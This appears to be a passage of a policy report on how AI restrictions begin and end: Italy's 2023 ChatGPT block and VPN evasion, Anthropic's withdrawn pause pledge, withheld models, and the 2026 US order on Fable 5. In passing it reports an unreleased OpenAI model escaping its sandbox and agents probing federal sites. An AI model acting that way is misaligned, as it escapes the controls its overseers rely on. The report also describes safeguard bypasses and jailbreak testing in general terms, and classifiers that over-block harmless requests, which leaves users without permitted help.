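A loss of that size seems too large for a month without a chatbot. Investors may have feared a longer period of strict regulation. The shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation but also fits the possibility that something else was hurting these companies. A portfolio that bet on the exposed Italian companies and against the others had lost only 1.5% after three days, compared with 5.5% by the end of the block, so most of the fall came well after the surprise. The 8.7% loss is therefore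 weak evidence of what ChatGPT was worth to Italian business in 2023.

The evidence on trading costs is more closely tied to the block itself. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares widened during those weeks, but it widened less for companies with many foreign shareholders, who still had access to ChatGPT.

### Getting round the block

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy by refusing connections that appeared to come from there. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian Google searches about VPNs with the level expected from patterns in other EU countries. On the first working day of the block, searches were 52 points above that level on a 0-to-100 index, and over the week they averaged about 21 points above it.

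The index measures search interest relative to its own peak, not the share of Italians who looked for a VPN, and it does not show how many used one. The same paper has some evidence on use from Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians on Tor's harder-to-detect connections rose by about 9% that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. Few people use Tor, and the researchers had no daily figures for VPNs, which are much more popular.

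Searches fell back within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think that people had found a way in and stopped looking, which would also explain why releases recovered so fast. But some people may have given up instead, and the fall in AI use among analysts suggests that many did. The same block could be nearly useless against one profession and fairly effective against another, because an analyst at a bank often can't install a VPN on a work computer, while a freelance programmer can do so in minutes.

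*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) analysed 15,005 posts in Italian about ChatGPT from X, dating from a week before the block to a week after it. Software classed 34% of the posts as negative in tone before the block, 61% during it and 36% afterwards. The researchers then read a random sample of 750 posts and found 152 that made an argument about the block, 100 against it and 52 in favour.

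The change in tone is too large to dismiss, but some of the negative posts may have come from people angry with OpenAI for mishandling personal data, not with the block. The most common argument, made in 28 posts, supported the block on privacy grounds. Among the critics, 25 called the block undemocratic, 22 worried that Italy would fall behind, and another 22 thought that other companies had long had their data. A third of the arguments favoured the block even though it had just taken away a popular free service, which suggests it was less unpopular than the paper's title implies.

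The evidence for "ineffective" is weaker. Of the 750 posts in the sample, 17 explained how to get round the block, 14 came from people who said they were using a VPN, and 11 advertised other chatbots. Bolici and colleagues had selected posts that contained at least one of ten keywords, including "VPN" and "alternative", which made posts about evasion more likely to be included. Their data show that evasion was open and easy to learn about, but not how common it was.

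The studies may also understate the harm to people who lost access, because they average over everyone in Italy, including people who never used ChatGPT and people who kept using it through a VPN. Suppose that 60% of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and half of those evaded the block. Only 30% would then have lost access, and an average fall of 6.4% across all programmers would mean an average fall of about 21% among them. Evasion may also have caused a small loss itself, because people had to set up VPNs. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally blamed the drop in releases on the time this took.

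Fatooreh Bonabi and colleagues tried to address the problem by repeating their analysis with only the first week of the block, when they assumed few people had a VPN yet. They got similar results, but interest in VPNs peaked that week, which makes the check less reassuring.

Restrictions on suppliers can be hard to enforce even when the supplier cooperates. OpenAI complied fully with Italy's order, but people in Italy could still use a VPN to reach the product because the company was serving it to the rest of Europe. A deployment limit in one country would have this weakness for as long as people in other countries could buy the model. If a developer withheld a model from everyone, there would be no foreign service for a VPN to reach.

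### Shadow use in offices and schools

An employer's ban is easier to break than Italy's block was, because an employee needs only a phone. It is also harder to study. Economists can track thousands of programmers through GitHub's public records, but there is no such record of what bank clerks or schoolchildren type into a chatbot at home. A company can monitor its own network, but this misses the personal devices that people will use if they want to avoid attention.

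The remaining evidence comes from surveys, whose results depend heavily on wording. An employee who reports using unapproved AI tools may work somewhere with no policy at all. To measure evasion, a survey has to ask people who know that a ban applies to them. Suppose that 40 of 100 employees report using unapproved tools, and that 25 of the 100 work under a ban. Anywhere from 0 to 25 employees could be breaking a ban, though journalists would probably report that 40% of workers defy their employers.

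Neither the Cisco nor the Samsung survey figures show how many people kept using banned tools. Bank risk managers may well be right that bans drove staff to unapproved tools, but this is an opinion, and it also made it easier to give employees what they wanted.

Students have a reason to deny using a banned chatbot, even in an anonymous survey. They may also be unsure what counts as using AI. A child in New York who reads the AI-written summary above her search results has used generative AI, but might truthfully say that she has never opened ChatGPT. Any survey of the 2026 moratoria would need to name products and ask about homework separately from lessons. It would also need to include similar students in districts without a ban, since AI use at home could change for reasons unrelated to the ban.

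The study of analysts' reports suggests a way to rely less on what people admit. A school system could run detection software on a large sample of homework from before and after a ban and measure only the change in the average, without accusing anyone. It would have to start before the ban. New York and Los Angeles can no longer do that for their current moratoria, but either could still study what happens when its moratorium ends.

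### Why the block ended, and what a longer one would cost

Kreitmeir and Raschky dated their first paper 20 April, nine days after Italy's data-protection authority set its conditions for restoring ChatGPT, so the authority could not have had their 50% figure when it decided what to ask for. The dates therefore do not support the conclusion that Italy restored ChatGPT because the block did economic harm and people could get around it.

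The authority could certainly hear complaints about the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues record that on 4 April Reuters quoted Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, as hoping that people could use ChatGPT again soon, because Italy would otherwise fall behind the rest of Europe. He made this competition argument a week before the authority set its terms. Data on programmers cannot show whether it influenced those terms, because that depends on what a few officials were thinking.

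The studies are also a poor guide to the effects of a long ban. Over a year, the harm might shrink if people found substitutes, as Samsung did with its in-house model, or grow if beginners failed to pick up new skills and competitors abroad pulled ahead. The early return to normal in releases suggests the harm would shrink, while the drop in new programming languages suggests it would grow, but both results are fragile and neither covers more than a month.

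The product has changed too. Italians lost a chatbot that was four months old and often wrong about code. Taking away the coding tools that Samsung's engineers use now would probably cause a loss far greater than 6%. This is a reason to expect stronger resistance to a deployment limit today than Italy met in 2023, at least once people rely on the model.

A pause on training would not take away anything people already used, so economists would have no sudden drop in output to measure. If the pause were worldwide, they would also have no unaffected country to compare with. They would have to estimate its cost by forecasting what the models it prevented could have done.

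## AI companies' commitments to pause or withhold models

A developer that pauses training loses time and perhaps its lead over rivals. In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, promised to pause anyway if its models ever became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew the promise 29 months later, without ever having stopped a model because of it.

### The promise of 2023

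Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules about catastrophic risks. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would stop training or deploying the model until they were. Anthropic sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such capable models would need.

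Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped that its staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that other companies would adopt similar policies, and that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade governments to act. It knew that it probably could not meet some of the later requirements alone, such as resisting misuse by a hostile state, but it hoped that governments would be helping by then.

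The promise also had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, of October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then make the case to the US government for regulation.

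Anthropic moved up to level 3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong case that its newest models would not help someone build a biological weapon. It added safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call the risk low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

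Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards at a reasonable cost. That is believable, and it counts as a success. But because the company could afford the safeguards, the case doesn't show whether it would have stopped if it couldn't.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its main argument was that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened, so it was giving up the promise in anticipation.

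Rivals had been just as free in 2023, so their freedom can't be the whole explanation. The difference was that Anthropic might now have to keep its word soon. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except a pause, potentially for years, or security so strict that it would have a similar effect. The research organisation RAND had described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

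Governments had not provided the help Anthropic expected either. The company wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain much traction at the federal level in the United States. The promise had required almost no sacrifice in 2023, when it concerned distant models. By 2026, Anthropic was likely to have to act on it, and would have had to do so alone.

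Anthropic's other argument was that the promise discouraged candour. The company itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and deciding that it had could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. As Williams and Freund explain, this gave the company a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, which could mislead everyone else about the risk. Where the evidence is as unclear as it is on biological risks, a company could put off the declaration without lying, by asking for another study. In 2025 Anthropic did apply the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, but it could afford them then.

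The incentive is real, but withdrawing the promise was not the only way to address it. Anthropic could have tried to let an outside body make the judgement about thresholds, much as Italy's regulator judged OpenAI's compliance. The company says, however, no well-established organisation does this sort of review.

### What Anthropic kept and added

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. It promised to keep its protections at least as strong as level 3 requires, whatever its competitors did, and turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the industry.

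Anthropic also kept a narrower promise to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures that Anthropic cannot yet match.

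These conditions are hard to meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. It is also unlikely to have strong evidence that every rival is careful. The new policy does not require Anthropic to stop in the ordinary case, where several companies are close together and some are less cautious. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit, as any company already could.

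In place of the old promise, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. Outside experts must review a report on highly capable models if the public version leaves out important information.

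Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. One goal was to build an in-house method of attacking its own safeguards that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company chose the goal and judged the result itself, but a dated target at least makes a failure visible.

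### Tied to the mast

Some critics of version 3.0 say that Anthropic employees had compared the policy to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. One recalled hearing the comparison more than a dozen times, often in reply to complaints that the company was speeding up the AI race. Others say that people chose jobs partly because they believed the promise.

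Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have taken the original policy for a binding promise, and said he wished it had not given that impression so strongly.

The critics have the better case about what Anthropic led people to expect. The warning about competitors fits the 2024 wording much better than the 2023 wording, whose escape clause covered only an extreme emergency. Anyone who joined the company or defended it in that first year had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not release it from its commitment. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. Karnofsky is right, though, that the company could always change its own rules, which a binding commitment would not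 have allowed.

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first but became more positive as they studied the new policy. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the danger of going ahead. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about the risks, which is the option they prefer. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

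They still see a loss, because a company that stopped work would show that it took the danger seriously. Publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends deployment would not cause the same alarm. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks since 2023 might now weaken their commitments without publishing anything in exchange. Finally, they argue that if only regulation can solve the problem of rivals, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

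They reasonably prefer honesty to an empty promise, but this assumes the promise was empty. Even if Anthropic would probably have broken it, the embarrassment of doing so could have put pressure on the company, and Anthropic's own account of its classifiers suggests that such pressure worked.

### Withholding a finished model

Companies have found it easier to hold back a finished model for a while than to promise not to build one. OpenAI set the best-known precedent in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, about nine months after the announcement, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had built and published their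 own replica.

GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, and many people remember the concern over its release as a false alarm. OpenAI had no product to sell, so it lost little by delaying the full release. Each stage of the release was irreversible, however, because anyone could download the model and keep it.

Anthropic had much more to lose in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group of cyberdefenders and providers of critical software under Project Glasswing. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It did so with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, at most ten weeks later.

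Anthropic launched the same underlying model that day under two names. Fable 5, for the public, has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on its answers. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies to those requests instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic restricted it to the Glasswing partners but planned to admit selected biologists and other vetted users. A government order of 12 June interrupted access to both models, and Anthropic later restored access.

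The restriction on general access therefore ended, but the restriction on the most dangerous abilities continued in a narrower form. Anthropic had set a condition in April, worked to meet it, and judged in June that it had done so. Some outside evidence supported that judgement. Participants in a bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a general method of getting past the safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing, and Anthropic conceded that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

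Like Samsung, Anthropic stood to earn money by deciding that it had met its own condition, but there is no sign that it cut corners. It set the classifiers so cautiously that they blocked some harmless requests, and said it would narrow them as soon as it could. Narrowing them would loosen the limit further without any announcement that a restriction had ended.

### Pauses in training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent researchers, but it did not lead to a pause. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The proposed pause was meant to be verifiable by outsiders, but nobody had a way to verify it, so any company that stopped would have had to trust the others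 to stop too.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its own systems misbehaved. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. In late September, OpenAI halted training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

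OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, but Condon's report dates the decision to 25 September, which would make it six days. OpenAI had a specific fault to fix and didn't have to settle whether more capable models would be safe in general.

Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November, had no such trigger. The company put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Some news reports confused this delay with other measures described in the essay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improved, and had limited its own staff's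 use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Those two measures are deployment limits, and only the pretraining delay is a pause in the sense used here.

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic was pausing voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but said that the industry had to slow down. By then, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day of its stock-market debut, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Voters had also turned against AI in the November midterm elections, according to CyberScoop. As in New York's schools, restrictions returned once people outside the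 institution were demanding them.

### What restraint costs

| Limit | What the company gave up | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 model, OpenAI | Little, as it had no product to sell | About 9 months | Full release |
| Promise to pause, Anthropic | Almost nothing until a threshold was near | 29 months | Withdrawn, never used to stop a model |
| Public access to Mythos-class models, Anthropic | Sales to the public | At most 10 weeks | Public release with safeguards; less guarded version restricted |
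| Training halt of September 2026, OpenAI | Training time | 6 to 11 days | Training resumed with new controls |
| Delay to pretraining, Anthropic | Training time | At least 6 weeks planned | Unended in early December 2026 |

The limits that lasted longest were those that did the least harm to the companies' business. None of the five cases shows a company keeping to a commercially damaging limit for more than a few months while its rivals carried on. Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, however, and companies may hold models back for long periods without telling anyone.

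Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead, and a second delay would use up the rest unless its rivals also slowed down. He has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the delay may test the company's resolve better than the 2023 promise did.

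Restraint can also benefit a company. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported, although unconfirmed rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption may have excited investors more than the delay did. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract recruits, and that rivals then copy the practices to compete for staff. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that if even Anthropic's standards are far too low, spreading them does little to make up for speeding up everyone's progress towards superintelligence.

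Amodei has also, perhaps unintentionally, given a rough measure of how much competition shortens the limits a company sets for itself. He wants a law that would make all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. That is four to six times as long as the 14-day wait Anthropic will try on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost too inadequate for words. If six more generations of models separate the present from the dangerous point, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Anthropic calls its version a first small step and may lengthen it.

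## Government limits on frontier models

The US government took frontier models off the market without a new law, months before Amodei asked for one to slow every developer down. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

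Ten days before the order, President Donald Trump had taken a much milder approach. His executive order of 2 June told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). Trump ruled out compulsory licences. The review period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), so the government had loosened its plan before anyone used it.

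### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, two months after deciding to withhold an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from the public. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could already do what the report described.

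The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" the company would need a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

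Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could obey the order only by cutting off Americans as well. This provoked more opposition than a narrower order would have. The National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos, was among those who lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

On Sunday 14 June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help the country's adversaries more than it hurt them (Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions*, 2026). Talks on Monday ended without a deal because officials still believed users could get round some of the safeguards (University of Georgia's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*). Britain lobbied for an exemption but reportedly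 had "zero chance" of getting one (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence was behind the order, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what criteria he would use to end it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Trump's tone had softened by then. He had come away from the G7 summit thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart". When Axios (2026) asked whether Anthropic threatened national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe".

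Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 stayed off, although it had stronger safeguards. The difference makes some sense, because with a list of approved institutions the government knows who the users are, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account.

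On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### A letter to one company

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within his department, can send such a letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The bureau had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein, nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

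Export law can apply inside the United States under the "deemed exports" rule. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, and the company may have needed some of them to fix the problem.

The legal basis was shaky. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

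It is also unclear whether letting people abroad use a model counts as exporting it. A user in Canada who sends a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

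The government could argue that a foreign rival might copy a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a close parallel in ordinary software. An expert can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, but the deemed export rules still exempt the program. By the same reasoning, the chance that someone could laboriously copy a model would not make every conversation with it an export.

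Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left the argument unsettled. Anthropic itself did not sue. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in Anthropic's position might also get faster results by negotiating. If they do negotiate, courts will seldom decide how far the department's power extends.

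A letter like this is as easy to withdraw as to send. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and were not required to. Lutnick could therefore impose the limit quickly, without first persuading colleagues who might later have defended it. HSF Kramer expects rules made by such letters to be volatile and prone to short-term reversals. A limit in a statute would take longer to adopt, but a commerce secretary could not end it with another letter.

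### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic wrote that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for the order looks weaker, but this is only Anthropic's account of their opinion.

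The promises about future conduct may matter more. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic's own list is more specific. The company promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, prompt warning of serious weaknesses, and a share of its computing power for government research. It described these promises as partly a continuation of existing work, so not all of them were new concessions.

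The order ended, but Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He had already reserved the right on 26 June to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

None of these measures kept foreigners away from the models. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship, but Fable 5 came back to users worldwide. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block the model for everyone, including Americans, and used export law because it was available. The way the order ended supports that view of Fable 5. The concern about foreigners seems to have been real for Mythos 5, since officials reportedly worried that a South Korean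 telecommunications company with access to it was too close to China.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how serious a method of bypassing a model's safeguards is. The draft has four criteria: how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily other people could find the method. An agreed scale would give governments a threshold for acting and an equally useful one for stopping, neither of which Lutnick had published in June.

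### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this limit, and that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

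Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that the public got the model on 9 July, so the limit lasted 13 days. During that time, government researchers tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer their questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a source who said the government had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

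The official was legally right, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its competitor's models. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary route. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that a company could not really refuse once the White House thought its model was a security risk (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

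Officials finished the voluntary framework in August and discussed it with more than a dozen companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right was asking for its release in September, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) also reported that the text was still secret.

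Secrecy makes such limits hard to study. If a developer secretly delays a launch at an official's request, outsiders cannot record that the limit existed, when it began, or what would end it. The GPT-5.6 case is public because journalists reported the government's request on 25 June, in articles that HSF Kramer cites, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

The framework also exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This seems backwards for a review before release, because open models are the ones a government cannot withdraw later. The exemption would make more sense if open models were far less capable, but Nextgov reported in June that Chinese open models were beginning to show hacking abilities similar to those of the leading American models.

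### A remedy or a retreat

On a favourable reading, the June order was a quick and effective remedy. The government learned of a weakness, the company fixed it, officials tested the repair, and access returned in stages, starting with users the government knew. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks. This resembles the Garante's conditional lifting of its block on ChatGPT in 2023.

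The Garante, however, had published its conditions, so anyone could compare them with what OpenAI did. Lutnick published none, and members of Congress had to ask what would satisfy him. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that on the day the order ended, it was still unclear which changes had met the department's concerns. If a government sets no conditions in advance, it can describe almost any end to a restriction as the result of compliance.

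Chatham House took the less favourable view, calling the lifting a "U-turn", the latest in a series. The administration was under a lot of pressure to lift the order. Cybersecurity firms wanted their tools back, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. The order also conflicted with the administration's own programme for selling American AI abroad. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) described this conflict four days after it began. By 15 June, Rozenshtein had written that both sides wanted a quick end to the ban because a long one might damage confidence in the whole American industry.

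Some of the evidence suggests that the government didn't simply back down. Britain's lobbying failed, and Lutnick first loosened the order only for American institutions. Trump was speaking warmly of Amodei by 19 June, yet Fable 5 stayed off for another 11 days. If complaints had been enough to end the order, the government would have had little reason to wait for a new classifier.

But the repair doesn't explain everything either. Anthropic reported that several less capable models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws, yet the government did not order those models off the market. Either it disagreed with Anthropic about the evidence or its concern was broader than the reported weakness. One official had given a different reason for the order, telling Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger, perhaps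 in a few weeks. If so, the order was meant to give the government time to strengthen its defences, and Anthropic's repair was irrelevant. There is no public evidence that those defences had improved enough by 30 June to meet the official's condition.

The limit on GPT-5.6 is a rough check on how much public pressure mattered. The public had never had the model, so nobody lost access to it. If angry users had shortened the Fable 5 order, the GPT-5.6 limit should have lasted longer, but it was five days shorter. The government seems to have been reluctant to impose long limits even when few people were complaining, though it also had less reason to worry about GPT-5.6, in which no outsider had reported a weakness comparable to Fable 5's.

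The most plausible account combines the two readings. The new classifier and the promises probably explain why the order ended when it did, while the pressure explains why the government accepted such a modest remedy. Anthropic found a repair within 18 days, so the government never had to choose between a danger it couldn't fix and a product that people wanted back. A flaw that was harder to repair would have better tested how it would make that choice. Anthropic, which doubts that perfect safeguards are possible, warned that recalling models over narrow weaknesses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A government that insisted on perfect safeguards would have to keep its limit indefinitely or eventually accept less.

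Even a longer order would not have paused development, because Anthropic could have kept training its next model while Fable 5 was unavailable.

### A new president

The reporting duties that President Joe Biden imposed in October 2023 ended mainly because the presidency changed hands, not because of how AI companies behaved. His executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, just under 15 months after Biden signed it.

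Biden's order placed little burden on developers, because it required information and did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. It was still repealed, as the Republican Party had promised six months earlier in its July 2024 platform, and the repeal did not require any new finding about the reports. Companies' own limits seem to last longest when they do the least harm to business, but a government's rule can fall because voters replace the person who made it. The repeal is the clearest case so far of a change of decision-makers ending a restriction on AI, much clearer than any in the school or company records.

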